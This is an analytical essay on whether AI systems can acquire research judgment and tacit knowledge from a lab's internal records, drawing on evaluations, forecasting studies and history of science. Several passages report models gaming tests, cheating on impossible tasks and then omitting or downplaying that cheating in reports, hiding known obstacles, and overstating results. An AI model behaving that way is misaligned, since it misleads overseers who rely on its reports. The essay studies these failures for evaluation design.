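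Training on bare results worked much better than training on explanations. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning first, accuracy fell to 48 percent, but the reasoning came from GPT-4.1 itself, which had been guessing. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, found a smaller difference with better explanations. Their 8-billion-parameter model reached 77.1 percent when trained on results alone, and a version that explained its choices reached 71.4 percent. GPT-5, without this training, reached 61.1 percent. One would expect this pattern if part of the skill is hard to state, but it could also mean that the explanations were still poor.

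The ideas in both studies came mainly from published work, so the studies miss most of the failed ideas that nobody wrote up. On a small set of unpublished projects, the accuracy of Wen's system fell to 63.6 percent.

Newer models have some of this skill without special training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had models propose 288 changes to programs for eight machine-learning contests, then ran the changed programs. The best forecaster, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted correctly whether a change would help or hurt 82 percent of the time. This was easier than judging a researcher's list of ideas, which are all supposed to work, because the team had asked for half of the changes to make the score worse. The forecasts explained about half of the variation in the results (an R² of 0.49). All five models underestimated large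 effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted 1.2. This weakness matters for research taste because much of its value lies in spotting the rare idea with a big effect.

None of those forecasters had seen records of earlier experiments on the same system. A lab's own AI system would have those records, and *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much they help. The team, based mainly at Amazon, assembled 2,653 records of experiments in nine settings. The experiments had taken about 172,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. Each record describes the starting system, the change and the result. A language model read the relevant records and then predicted the results of changes it hadn't seen.

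In five of the settings, the records raised the average rank correlation between predictions and results from 0.51 to 0.77. Records from other models helped less, raising it from 0.63 to 0.73 in a separate test. When the model picked three of 16 experiments to run, records from the same setting cut the loss from missing the best one by 58 percent on average. The records also mattered more than which model was used. In one setting, among 13 language models, the weakest with records (0.64) beat the strongest without them (0.62). Making Claude Opus 5 reason for longer raised its score from 0.61 to 0.65, while giving it the records raised it to 0.89 with no extra reasoning.

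This is the closest published test of whether a system can learn research judgment from a lab's records. No engineer had to explain why a change worked. But these records were probably much cleaner than a frontier lab's, because one team ran the experiments and recorded them all, including the failures, in a single format. The pretraining experiments also used models of at most 190 million parameters, and the study didn't test whether the lessons hold for models a thousand times larger.

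Records can also mislead. A simple statistical method predicted that a variant of the Muon optimizer would improve the model Nanochat, because similar changes had helped other models. The variant made Nanochat worse because Nanochat already used Muon. Claude Opus 5 predicted the result almost exactly without any records. A system needs some understanding of why a change helped before it can tell whether it will help again.

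### Choosing the next step

Researchers also decide what to do next when a result is confusing. Anthropic tested models on this using the 129 detours from its researchers' sessions, which involved work such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. Each model saw only the work before the detour and suggested a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the suggestion was better than what the researcher had done.

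Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of these comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026, about 17 more of the 129 moments.

Anthropic chose moments when the researcher was about to go wrong, so a model could win by suggesting almost anything sensible. The second figure therefore doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than the company's researchers. When Anthropic ran the test on 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move had been strong, the models won only about 20 percent of the time. Neither figure is an overall score, because nobody knows how often researchers face each kind of moment. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is more informative because both models were compared with the same researchers' choices at the same moments.

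The judge is another weakness. It could see where the researcher's step had led, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion, so the judge had to predict the result. It was also a Claude model judging other Claude models, though the 20 percent figure shows that it didn't simply favour them.

Anthropic doesn't say that it trained the models on sessions like these, so the improvement may come from better general ability. Choosing the next step in an investigation is also a much smaller decision than choosing which investigation to start. In the same report, Anthropic says that people still have the advantage in choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Anthropic also judged in June 2026 that its latest model was well below its human engineers at automated AI research and development. All of this is compatible with the test, because a model can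 get better at avoiding detours within an investigation while people still decide what to investigate.

Anthropic suggests that taste may be another ability that models lack at first and later acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. That could be right, but examples that could teach a model to choose problems are much scarcer than jokes.

### What recorded choices can't teach

A lab runs thousands of small experiments for each full-size pretraining run, so it has few records of decisions about full-size runs. Wang's results suggest that records help less when there are few of them. In the setting with the fewest records, 34 experiments on training a model to write code, the records raised the rank correlation by 0.14. In the other four, with between 180 and 536 records, they raised it by about 0.3. The comparison is loose because the settings differ in other ways. The K2 run had 40 rollbacks,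 close to the number of records in the smallest setting. A lab could add rollbacks from smaller models if large models fail in similar ways. For the decision to start a huge run with untested changes, it might have ten examples, made by a few people under conditions that no longer hold.

Most records also leave out how the alternatives would have turned out. The K2 logs show that going back to step 196,000 worked, but not whether going back to step 198,000 would also have worked and saved the team 2,000 steps. Wang's team avoided this problem by running every candidate, which is practical with small models. A lab that kept its checkpoints can still go back and try the alternative, which isn't possible with most human decisions. Testing step 198,000 would have meant repeating about 1,600 steps, or roughly 55 billion tokens, to get past the trouble. A lab might run that test once or twice to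 learn a general lesson, but not for every rollback.

The recorded choices may also have been poor. A model trained to imitate the TEA laser builders would have specified precisely machined electrodes, and one trained on Marin's early decisions would have left out QK-Norm. Using citations to teach a model research taste has the same problem. Citations record what attracted attention, so a model that predicts them well may have learned what is fashionable.

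Training on results instead of choices avoids much of this. Systems that predict experiments learn from what happened, so their predictions can differ from those of the people who ran the experiments. AlphaGo could similarly improve on human habits because every game has a winner. The result of a rollback or a choice of learning rate is known within hours or days. But it may never become clear whether a research direction was worth two years of a team's time, particularly if the lab dropped it after two months. For decisions like that, a system would have little to learn from except people's choices, including those of people with poor judgment.

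## Tests of AI systems on real research problems

A model can predict the results of experiments well and still be unable to work out why an experiment went wrong. OpenAI, Anthropic and a few outside groups have therefore given AI systems problems that researchers had to solve. Some of the systems could read internal code.

### Forty-one bugs from OpenAI's experiments

OpenAI introduced its Internal Research Debugging Evaluation in July 2026. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's testing and safety report for that family of models, describes the evaluation as a set of 41 real bugs from the company's research experiments. Each had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI chose debugging because bugs waste computing power and delay research results. Much of debugging is also searching through a lot of information, which doesn't require building new infrastructure, so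 OpenAI expects progress in debugging to be an early sign of progress in research generally.

OpenAI doesn't list exactly what the models can inspect. In its comments on the results, it mentions searching large codebases, inspecting experiments and identifying likely causes of failure, so the models evidently get code and some record of what happened when it ran. It's unclear whether they also get the wikis, incident reports and chat from the time. If they don't, the test covers only part of what a lab's own AI system could read.

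In six of the tasks, nobody tells the model what to look for. It has to rediscover misaligned behaviour (a model acting against its developers' intentions) or a faulty training environment that OpenAI's researchers had found in a real experiment. These tasks come closest to the TEA laser builders' problem of not knowing what to ask.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in its family, and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra both did meaningfully better than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. In September GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol and scored 78.05 percent, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). That matches 32 of the 41 bugs. But GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which came out later that month, scored slightly lower than their GPT-5.6 predecessors.

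The test has so few bugs that each one moves the score by 2.4 points, and a 95 percent confidence interval for Astra's score runs from about 63 to 88 percent. Six of the tasks gave no prompt about what to look for, and Astra's nine failures could include all of them or none, so the overall score doesn't show whether Astra is good at noticing problems that nobody has pointed out.

Astra's score was below the level that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability in AI self-improvement. OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, defined High in 2025 as having roughly the same effect as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. In November a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, became OpenAI's first externally released model to reach High, according to the company's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The rating is a judgment about self-improvement as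 a whole, so it doesn't show how many of the 41 bugs the newer model can fix.

### What solved and unsolved bugs show

When a model solves one of these bugs, the files it had, its general knowledge and whatever it could run were enough. The original researchers may have relied on a colleague's memory and a feel for the system that only comes from years at OpenAI, but the model solved the bug without either.

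Even so, the answer may not have been written down. The PyTorch error that disrupted GPT-4.5's training was in public code, but the engineers had no document connecting it with their crashes. A model that finds such an error has worked out an unwritten explanation from the records, so the barrier argument doesn't hold for that bug.

A solved bug is weaker evidence if traces of the solution remained in the files. A later version of the code contains the fix, and the chat about it probably contains the explanation. OpenAI doesn't describe how it removed such traces, and they are easy to miss. In a biology test that OpenAI has retired, each question had one correct answer among five candidates, and the models weren't supposed to know how many were correct. Some interim versions of the model inferred the number from a variable whose name included "single_true".

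The nine bugs that Astra didn't solve are harder to interpret. The decisive fact may have been missing from the files. Astra may also have overlooked a fact that was there, or found it and treated it as unimportant. Or the diagnosis may have required an experiment that Astra couldn't run. Only the first explanation supports the claim that models lack know-how that isn't in the records.

Comparing successive models on the same bugs can rule out some of these explanations. Both system cards describe 41 bugs from the same test. If the files also stayed the same, they must have contained enough information to solve every bug that GPT-5.6 Sol missed and Astra solved, so Sol failed on those bugs because of its own limits. Unless leaks or lucky guesses inflated Astra's score, a model can solve at least 78 percent of these bugs without asking anyone, and a better model may solve some of the remaining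 nine.

That share probably wouldn't carry over to the rest of AI research. Researchers had noticed and eventually fixed each of these bugs, so the set contains no problems they failed to solve. A bug also has a definite cause, and an engineer can usually confirm a fix by rerunning the code, but nobody can check a choice between two research directions that way.

### The test that OpenAI retired

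Results were much worse on an earlier test, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, where OpenAI's models succeeded on only a few percent of attempts. The test used 20 research and engineering bottlenecks from inside the company, each of which had delayed a major project by at least a day. They included unexplained drops in performance, strange measurements during training and subtle bugs. The model had to diagnose the cause of each problem in an isolated computing environment containing the relevant code and files from the runs.

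OpenAI reviewed the test and found that some of the problems were unsolvable under the test conditions. This makes the results hard to interpret, and they don't necessarily show that the models lacked something OpenAI's staff knew. OpenAI dropped the test from its self-improvement evaluations in July 2026, when it introduced the debugging test.

OpenAI doesn't say how many problems were unsolvable or why. A crucial log may have been missing, a diagnosis may have required a test on thousands of chips, or the expected answer may have been one of several reasonable ones. Even a missing log wouldn't show that the lab lacked it, because the people who built the test could have left it out.

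The unsolvable problems probably don't account for most of the failures. If a model scored 4 percent and half of the 20 problems were unsolvable, its success rate on the other ten would still be only 8 percent. It would reach Astra's rate on the debugging test only if 19 of the 20 were unsolvable. The models of the time were therefore probably bad at most of these problems, for whatever reason. However, the rise from a few percent to 78 percent doesn't measure progress, because the problems changed along with the models.

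### Finding out by experiment

Claude's diagnosis of crashing training jobs at Anthropic shows why it matters whether a model can run tests. Claude could test whether a debugging flag was able to crash jobs, so nobody needed to have written that down. A model that could only read files might have failed even with every document Anthropic had, and an observer might then have blamed the failure on missing know-how. But Anthropic chose to publicise this case, so we can't tell from it how often similar attempts fail.

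Another of OpenAI's tests, KernelGen 1P, lets the model use both documents and experiments. The model has to write kernels, the small programs that carry out individual operations on a chip, for hardware that OpenAI designed for its own use. Public text probably contains little about programming these chips. The model gets reference materials, a program that measures speed, and tests that check whether its kernels give correct results. The kernels must run faster than a baseline, and the model may not use tricks such as doing the work on a different processor.

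OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra performs strongly on this test, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. That counts against the third line of the barrier argument, because the models seem to have picked up unpublished know-how from a manual and timing measurements. However, OpenAI may also have trained them on similar work. Few parts of research give feedback as quickly as a kernel, which runs in a fraction of a second, and a pretraining run takes months.

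### Changing what the model knows

None of these tests can establish whether missing information caused a failure, because each model worked with one fixed set of information. Finding out requires giving the model the missing information and seeing whether it then succeeds.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and that neither model had seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent.

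These low scores don't show that the models lacked a recorded fact, because the people who invented the method had no description of it either. They may have had other advantages, such as the memory of many failed attempts, but a model given all their notes from before the discovery would still have had to invent the method.

Epoch AI also tested two newer models, which already had knowledge of the method. They did better but did not fully solve the task. The results cover only two of the four cases needed for a full comparison.

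| | Had not seen the method | Knew of the method |
|---|---|---|
| Older models | 15 and 2 percent of the human gain | No result |
| Newer models | No result | Better, but not a full solution |

The newer models were presumably stronger in general, and they also had information that the older ones lacked. Either could explain the improvement, and the experiment can't separate them. Epoch AI could easily fill the top right cell by giving GPT-5.6 Sol a written description of the method and running the test again. The bottom left is harder to fill because nobody can reliably remove one method from a model and leave its other abilities intact. Epoch AI would need a newly invented method that the newer models hadn't been trained on.

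OpenAI's security tests suggest how much prior knowledge can inflate a score. ExploitBench asks models to turn known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score, but in one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different one it remembered instead. OpenAI then built a version of the test with flaws that became public only after the model's knowledge cutoff, and Astra succeeded 31.5 percent of the time. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, since the original test gives partial credit and combines five attempts. Even so, a test of what a model can learn from a lab's records should use problems the model can't solve from memory.

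*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) varied what the same model was told. It is based on a public competition in which entrants train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. In each of 19 tasks, an agent got the code behind one speed record and had to reproduce the improvement that led to the next. The agent worked without hints or with one or more of three kinds: pseudocode (an outline of the program's steps), a prose description of the changes, and a short document in the style of a research paper.

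The score is the share of the human speed-up that the agent recovered:

fraction recovered = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

If the old record was ten minutes, the new record was eight, and the agent's code took nine and a half, the agent recovered 0.5 of the 2 minutes saved, or 25 percent.

Without hints, none of the agents recovered more than about 20 percent of the speed-up on average. Hints helped, but even the best agent recovered less than half. The models included o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which are now long out of date, so the absolute scores are a poor guide to current systems. Comparing scores with and without hints remains more useful. If a model improves with a hint, it lacked information before, but if it still falls well short when given a description of the answer, missing information was only part of the problem.

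The hints may have left out small details that mattered, as the articles about the TEA laser did, because pseudocode can list the right steps but omit the exact settings. But the agents also had an easier task than they would inside a lab. Every hint was short, relevant and correct, so they didn't have to find it among thousands of old experiments or decide whether to believe it.

### Failures with the facts available

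Some failures have little to do with missing facts. PostTrainBench Lite, another of OpenAI's tests, gives a model one H100 chip, internet access, a store of public datasets and five hours to improve a small open model's score on a test such as grade-school mathematics. The model can look up detailed public accounts of how other people have done this, including the one for Tülu 3. A score of 0 means no improvement, and a score of 1 means matching the version that the open model's developers trained to follow instructions.

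GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra beat GPT-5.5 on this test, but OpenAI found that they often relied on a narrow set of strategies and couldn't yet reliably design and carry out a full training recipe across different models and goals. When they reasoned for longer, they sometimes tuned their work too closely to the evaluation. OpenAI calls this a poor research decision, and it also lowered their scores. Engineers who make this mistake usually know the textbook warning against it.

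Epoch AI found similar weaknesses when it tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Epoch AI staff graded the work by hand and gave GPT-6.2 Astra an average of 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 an average of 82 percent, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. The models did best at analysing a data center, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor.

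On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. More documents wouldn't obviously make a model try a second approach. The trouble with key findings is more ambiguous, because what counts as important depends partly on what Epoch AI's readers care about, which its staff may never have written down. A few dozen old drafts with the editors' changes might help a good deal.

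The models also preferred their own output to better human work, and the agent that interviewed simulated employees overrated its own work. Both results are worrying for any plan that relies on a model to check itself.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose answers were unpublished. The agents did all the engineering the work needed, but the original authors rejected both results. With only two questions, the test is closer to a pair of case studies than a measurement. The original authors also had knowledge that the agents didn't, and may have learned from their own failures which explanations to distrust. It would be useful to repeat the test with new agents, give only some of them the original authors' notes, and have those authors judge the results without knowing which agents had seen the notes.

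A model's report of its work can be inaccurate even when the work itself is sound. In Epoch AI's October test, the models' write-ups overstated their results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit obstacles they knew about from their reports. UK AISI gave GPT-5.6 Sol machine-learning tasks with impossibly high targets. According to OpenAI's summary, the model often played down its cheating or left it out of its report, although it had called the strategy cheating in its private reasoning.

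In these cases the model had the relevant fact and didn't pass it on. That damages the records as well as the experiment. If agents write most of a lab's reports and some of those reports hide obstacles, the next system to search the archive will find reports that a method worked when it didn't. Complete transcripts would help, since they may show what a report omits, but only if someone thinks to check them.

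### The comparison nobody has published

None of these tests measures how much a lab's internal records contribute. To do so, a lab would give the same model the same problems without the records, with the records, and with the records and the chance to ask staff.

A model can't debug code it doesn't have, and a test that withheld the code would repeat the problem with OpenAI-Proof Q&A. So the first condition should include a description of the problem, the current code and the ability to run it. The second would add the rest of the lab's internal records, from earlier versions of the code to chat. The third would also let the model send questions to people.

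The problems should be ones that the lab solved after the model's knowledge cutoff. For each, the lab would freeze its records as of the day somebody first noticed the problem, because later records might contain the answer. An engineer from another team could then try each problem with the frozen records and no help from colleagues. If the engineer succeeds, the problem is solvable under the second condition, so if the model fails on it, the likely cause is a weakness in the model.

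Whoever fixed a bug could simply give the model the answer, so it would be better for the model to question people who worked on the same system at the time but don't know how the problem was resolved. Even they might do some of the model's reasoning for it, so the lab should log every question and answer. Some answers will turn out to have been in the records already, which means the model's search failed. Others will be things nobody wrote down but the person can explain. Sometimes the person won't know, or will only be able to say that something looks wrong.

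Suppose that the model solves 45 of 100 problems without the records, 75 with them and 85 when it can also ask staff. The two differences are:

contribution of the records = 75 − 45 = 30 problems

further contribution of staff = 85 − 75 = 10 problems

In this invented example, the records would remove 30 of the 55 failures, a little over half. The last 15 would not all belong to the residue, because the model might have reasoned badly in some of them. The lab could repeat the test with a stronger model and see how many of the 15 remain.

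The lab would also have to limit and report how much computing power the model uses, because a model without the records might still solve a problem by repeating experiments that the lab had already run. If the model succeeds equally often with and without the records but uses ten times as much computing power without them, the records are still valuable.

OpenAI's 41 bugs would be a reasonable start, but they are too few to establish firmly whether access to staff helps. If a model with access to staff solved six bugs that it failed without them, and failed one that it solved without them, its success rate would be 12 percentage points higher with staff. But if staff made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about one time in eight. Several attempts at each bug would reduce the effect of luck, but only more bugs would show whether the result applies beyond this set.

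People would need to read the transcripts as well as the final answers. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it found so much cheating that it didn't consider the result a robust measurement of the model's abilities. A model that can search a whole archive has more ways to find a leaked solution.

Testing only on debugging would also make the records look more useful than they are. The lab should add problems such as how far to rewind a failing run, whether to believe a surprising result, and which three of ten proposed experiments to run. Some of these have no single right answer, so experienced researchers would have to judge the model's choices without knowing what it had been able to read.

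The main expense is access to staff. Five attempts at each of 41 bugs, with four questions per attempt, would interrupt some of the industry's best-paid engineers 820 times. Comparing the model with and without the records would take almost none of their time once the problems were ready. A lab that already tests its models on its own bugs could run this comparison by changing which files the model can open.

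## Whether some knowledge exists only among people who work together

An AI system that questions a lab's staff can get only the answers that someone on the staff is able to give. If Harry Collins is right that people acquire collective tacit knowledge only by taking part in a community, the system would still lack some of the lab's knowledge after reading every file and interviewing every engineer.

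### The argument from talk

Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, make the case in three steps:

1. Experts decide which work to take seriously using judgment that they acquire by talking in small, closed groups.
2. Little of that talk reaches the written literature.
3. Language models learn from written text, so they lack the judgment.

On this account, almost nothing is written about a new scientific idea at first. People argue about it in person, often beside the equipment, and most ideas are abandoned at this stage. The rest move into email, preprints and journals, but by then the experts have largely agreed on what to think of them. A model trained on the literature would therefore do well on settled science and badly at the frontier. Collins and Thorne accept that people eventually write down much of this knowledge, as they did with the TEA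 laser's short lead. But new practices that nobody has yet explained keep appearing, so the written record is always incomplete.

They make an exception for what they call hypernormal science, where researchers agree so completely on methods that progress means solving predefined puzzles. They give molecular biology as an example and see no reason why machines shouldn't contribute there. Parts of AI training look similar. Engineers can time a kernel, and anyone can accept the result without having a feel for the field. But when Marin's 32-billion-parameter run was in trouble, experienced people disagreed about whether it was doomed.

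### Ten physicists and a paper none of them would study

The evidence for the first step comes mainly from a small survey. Late in 2010 a university physicist sent Collins a published paper arguing that LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, could never work because the light in its detectors travels through a vacuum. In *Rejecting knowledge claims*, Collins describes emailing the paper to a dozen scientists in the field and asking what they would do with it. Ten replied, and none intended to study it further, though one physicist called it "professionally done".

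Collins and Thorne list eight reasons for ignoring the paper. The physicists had not heard of the journal, the author or the article. The author had little record of achievement, the paper and its journal kept citing the same small circle, the argument was a familiar kind of attack on relativity, and the style seemed wrong. Collins himself added the eighth reason, that a physicist's training directs attention to some journals and away from others.

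Collins and Thorne regard nearly all of these judgments as tacit. That seems too strong, because the physicists themselves gave seven of the eight reasons by email within days. Some had looked the author up on the web, which an AI agent could also do.

The tacit part may be knowing how much weight to give such reasons. "I've never heard of him" is a good reason only if the speaker would probably have heard of anyone important. A new student, for example, hasn't heard of most good physicists. A system that searched years of a lab's chat and found no mention of an author would have similar evidence, if the staff discuss the people they respect in writing.

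Collins, Reyes-Galindo and Ginsparg (2017), in *A note concerning primary source knowledge*, tested how much an outsider can learn from a paper's text alone. They used the program that screens submissions to arXiv, where physicists post papers before publication. The program compares a paper's vocabulary and style with those of established research communities. Over a year, human moderators rejected 537 physics submissions, and the program had flagged 88 percent of those it could process. The program would also have flagged the paper from Collins's survey.

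The researchers then chose four competently written papers that insiders ignored or distrusted, and the program found nothing suspicious in any of them. One was a 1996 paper by Joseph Weber, who founded the field of gravitational-wave detection but whose claims had lost credibility by about 1975. Its result would have deserved a Nobel Prize if correct, yet Collins couldn't find anyone in the field who had read it.

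This is better evidence than the survey was that insiders know something a paper doesn't contain. But the program never looked at what people had written about the four papers. Reyes-Galindo, who had trained as a physicist, learned that one was suspect by reading a referee's report that dismissed the dispute behind it as a "silly polemic". A leading journal had rejected another of the papers and then published a critique of it. In both cases the insiders' verdict was in writing, though not always in public. A lab's chat contains the same kind of private verdict, and a system inside the lab could read it.

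### Chatbots that had orders to believe fringe physics

Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, show what can happen when a model relies on a bad set of documents. Two physicists on the team picked ten papers on gravitational waves and ten on the fine-structure constant, a number that physicists can measure but can't yet derive from theory. All twenty came from viXra, a server for work outside the scientific mainstream. The team uploaded each set to a separate chatbot based on GPT-5.1 and told the chatbots to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that would lead back to viXra.

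The physicists wrote eleven questions and marked the answers out of ten for correctness. The ordinary version of GPT-5.1 scored between 6 and 10, while the fringe chatbots scored between 0 and 2. In one fringe chatbot's answer, the fine-structure constant followed from the best way to pack spheres. The answers were fluent enough that the team's other members couldn't have spotted the errors without the physicists. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per subject, and setting up a chatbot took a few more.

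The chatbots followed the team's instruction to trust the uploaded papers, so their low scores don't show that a model can't distinguish fringe physics from the mainstream. The ordinary model mostly agreed with the physicists. Collins and colleagues attribute this to the amount of mainstream physics on the internet, and they may be right. To test the model's own judgment, they would need to upload the same papers without that instruction, or mix them with good papers and ask the model to separate the two.

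A lab that told its system to treat internal records as authoritative would make the same mistake. The system would fluently repeat any errors in them, such as the conclusion that SGD had failed on Meta's OPT-175B. The danger may be greater than in physics, because no large body of public text exists to contradict a wrong message about a lab's unpublished methods. But a chat archive usually includes some objections and later corrections, whereas the fringe chatbots' files contained neither, and their instructions ruled out looking for them elsewhere.

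The team also gave some unmodified models a trick request to write up, for a physics journal, a supposed LIGO detection of a neutron star ten times as massive as the sun spiralling into a black hole of 1,000 solar masses. Only one or two noticed that a neutron star can't be that heavy, and none noticed that LIGO couldn't have detected such a massive black hole. Both facts follow from published physics, so they aren't known only through conversation among physicists. The models failed to question the premise, and a request to write up a finding gave them little reason to.

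### How much of a lab's talk is already text

Collins and Thorne count email and text messages as a continuation of conversation once people know each other in person. By that definition, a lab's chat contains much of the talk they mean. Six engineers arguing about a failing run in a chat channel are a small, closed group of experts, and their discussion leaves a transcript. The second step of Collins and Thorne's argument is therefore much weaker for a system inside a lab than for one trained on public text.

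They also warn against letting models learn from speech in general. They argue that human science works because experts control who joins the conversation, and that nobody could check so much new material. A lab has already solved much of this problem by choosing whom to hire and who can post in each channel.

Still, people leave a lot out of chat. *Why do scientists burn jet fuel when they could email*, the abstract of a talk to physicists, gives five reasons for meeting in person: building trust, passing on tacit knowledge, communicating efficiently, meeting people by chance, and showing commitment. Trust is probably the hardest of these to recover from text. People whom Marin's engineers trusted privately reassured them about their troubled run, and outsiders know this only because somebody later mentioned it in a report. Even a complete transcript might not have shown whose opinions the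 engineers trusted.

A system could partly make up for this by checking whose past predictions had come true. It might do so better than people, who tend to remember a friend's successes. But it would need a written record of the predictions, and engineers may be less willing to write "this run is dead" in a channel that their manager, a lawyer and an AI agent can read.

Close colleagues also write very short messages. "Same as March" may be a full explanation of a problem to the three people who were there in March. A system could search that month's records, but if they agreed on the cause over lunch, it would find only the problem's symptoms.

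Recording meetings would capture more, and transcription software makes this cheap. But people who know they are being recorded may save their frankest opinions until after the meeting. They would be keeping those opinions secret from colleagues, though they could easily state them.

### Whether an AI system can join the group

Collins and Thorne think a language model that could listen to physicists' conversations might learn much as Collins did. He isn't a physicist, but he spent 45 years among gravitational-wave researchers and has twice passed a test in which judges try to tell an outsider's answers from an expert's. His passing is impressive evidence of how much a person can learn about a field by talking, without doing the experiments.

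Even so, Collins found that he couldn't make all the physicists' judgments about what to take seriously. He and Thorne attribute this to his lack of a general apprenticeship in physics, which the researchers had completed before they specialised. They expect a model to have the same weakness because it takes in text haphazardly instead of through a structured education. They don't test whether the structure matters, and many people move into AI research from physics or mathematics without a standard apprenticeship in it and learn the local standards on the job.

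Collins and Thorne's evidence about what models can do is already old. In April 2025 they gave 20 language models a variation on the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three boxes, which hide a car and two goats. The host opens another box to reveal a goat, and the contestant can double the chance of winning the car by switching to the remaining box. In the new version, the players are survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 models advised switching, and none considered that a survivor might prefer a goat. All ten people whose answers Collins and Thorne analysed considered it, but the researchers had discarded four other replies, including an unexplained "yes" and an unexplained "no".

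Collins and Thorne expect later models to solve the puzzle, but only because people will have discussed it in writing. A correct answer from a current model therefore wouldn't count against their view. To test it, they would need new puzzles for each model, written after its training ended.

Results in mathematics now clearly contradict their broader claim that models fail as soon as a question is new. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* cites a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, announced in July 2026, that somebody found with Anthropic's Fable model. A short calculation confirms it, and the model can't have copied it from human discussion, because nobody had found one before.

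But a calculation can't settle whether an idea deserves a year's work. The same paper reports the mathematician Terence Tao's observation that results found by AI often lead to fewer seminars and collaborations than results found by people. The people who prompted the model often can't answer questions about the result or give talks on it. A community evidently does more with a result than check it, and AI systems haven't yet taken over that other work.

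A community's standards also change. Because of Weber's reputation, physicists twice published refutations of later claims that they would otherwise have ignored. By 1996 they had stopped responding. A model that had learned the earlier standards would have wasted time on the later paper. A model trained once on a lab's archive would have the same problem, while an agent that read the lab's channels every day would be only slightly behind the staff, as a new employee is.

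Spangher and colleagues found that the gap between written criteria and a model trained on examples grows with the number of people judging. That fits Collins's idea that groups hold standards nobody has fully stated. But the gap measures what a model learned from examples, so it isn't evidence of knowledge that exists only within the group.

How much an agent learns by taking part will depend on how the staff treat it. If it proposes an experiment and three engineers explain why the idea is bad, it gets the same lesson as a new employee, provided it keeps a note. Engineers who think a colleague has misunderstood something will often take the time to explain, but if an agent misunderstands, they may just close the chat window.

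A lab could test for collective tacit knowledge by asking new employees and an AI agent to predict which proposals a team will pursue. Both would have access to the same channels and documents, and would make predictions on arrival and after one, three and six months. If the employees kept improving after the agent had stopped, they would probably be learning something from the team that the agent wasn't. The lab could then give the agent recordings of meetings to see whether it had only been missing what people said aloud.

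### When people move without documents, and documents without people

History provides some rough versions of this experiment. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis 2013) describes how physicists tried to build cyclotrons, machines that accelerate particles, in the 1930s. The Berkeley group that invented the cyclotron published many papers about it, but other laboratories often failed to build one until they hired someone who had trained at Berkeley. Even Merle Tuve, one of the best experimental physicists of the time, brought in a Berkeley graduate when he built his. The graduates clearly had knowledge that the papers lacked. Some of it may have been skill, and some may have been facts that could have been written down in a few lines.

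AI companies have had similar experiences. The founders of the French company Mistral AI came from Meta and Google DeepMind, and released a competitive small language model in September 2023, about five months after starting the company. They must have brought a great deal of knowledge with them, but people can write down much of what they remember, so the founders' speed doesn't show that this knowledge couldn't be put into words. They were also talented and well funded, which may explain some of their speed.

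The best-known study of documents moving without people is MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), which draws on historical records and designers' recollections. They concluded that weapons design depends partly on knowledge embodied in people, so if designers stopped work and trained no successors, a later generation would have to reinvent much of what they knew.

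Mackenzie and Spinardi's newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* gives the Soviet programme as an example. The Soviets obtained a detailed description of the American design through espionage, but copying it took them four years, slightly longer than the original project. Designers at the American laboratories insisted that their large computer simulations had not removed the need for human judgment.

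Britain had written knowledge and several scientists who had worked on the American project, yet its programme also took longer than the American one. If the Soviet programme had mainly lacked experienced people, one would expect the British to have done noticeably better. But both countries also had to build an industry, and they had different resources and priorities, so the time each took is a poor measure of know-how.

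Dennis describes a closer comparison, between two American laboratories. The second had access to all the written knowledge of the first, but its first two tests failed. These failures are not strong evidence for tacit knowledge, because the second laboratory's designers had deliberately tried designs very different from the first's. They could not have learned how to make those work from any archive. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme slower and more expensive but probably doesn't stop it.

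These studies also define tacit knowledge broadly. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's description of it as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be)" made explicit. This covers both what the designers had never written down and what they couldn't have, and the history doesn't show how much there was of each.

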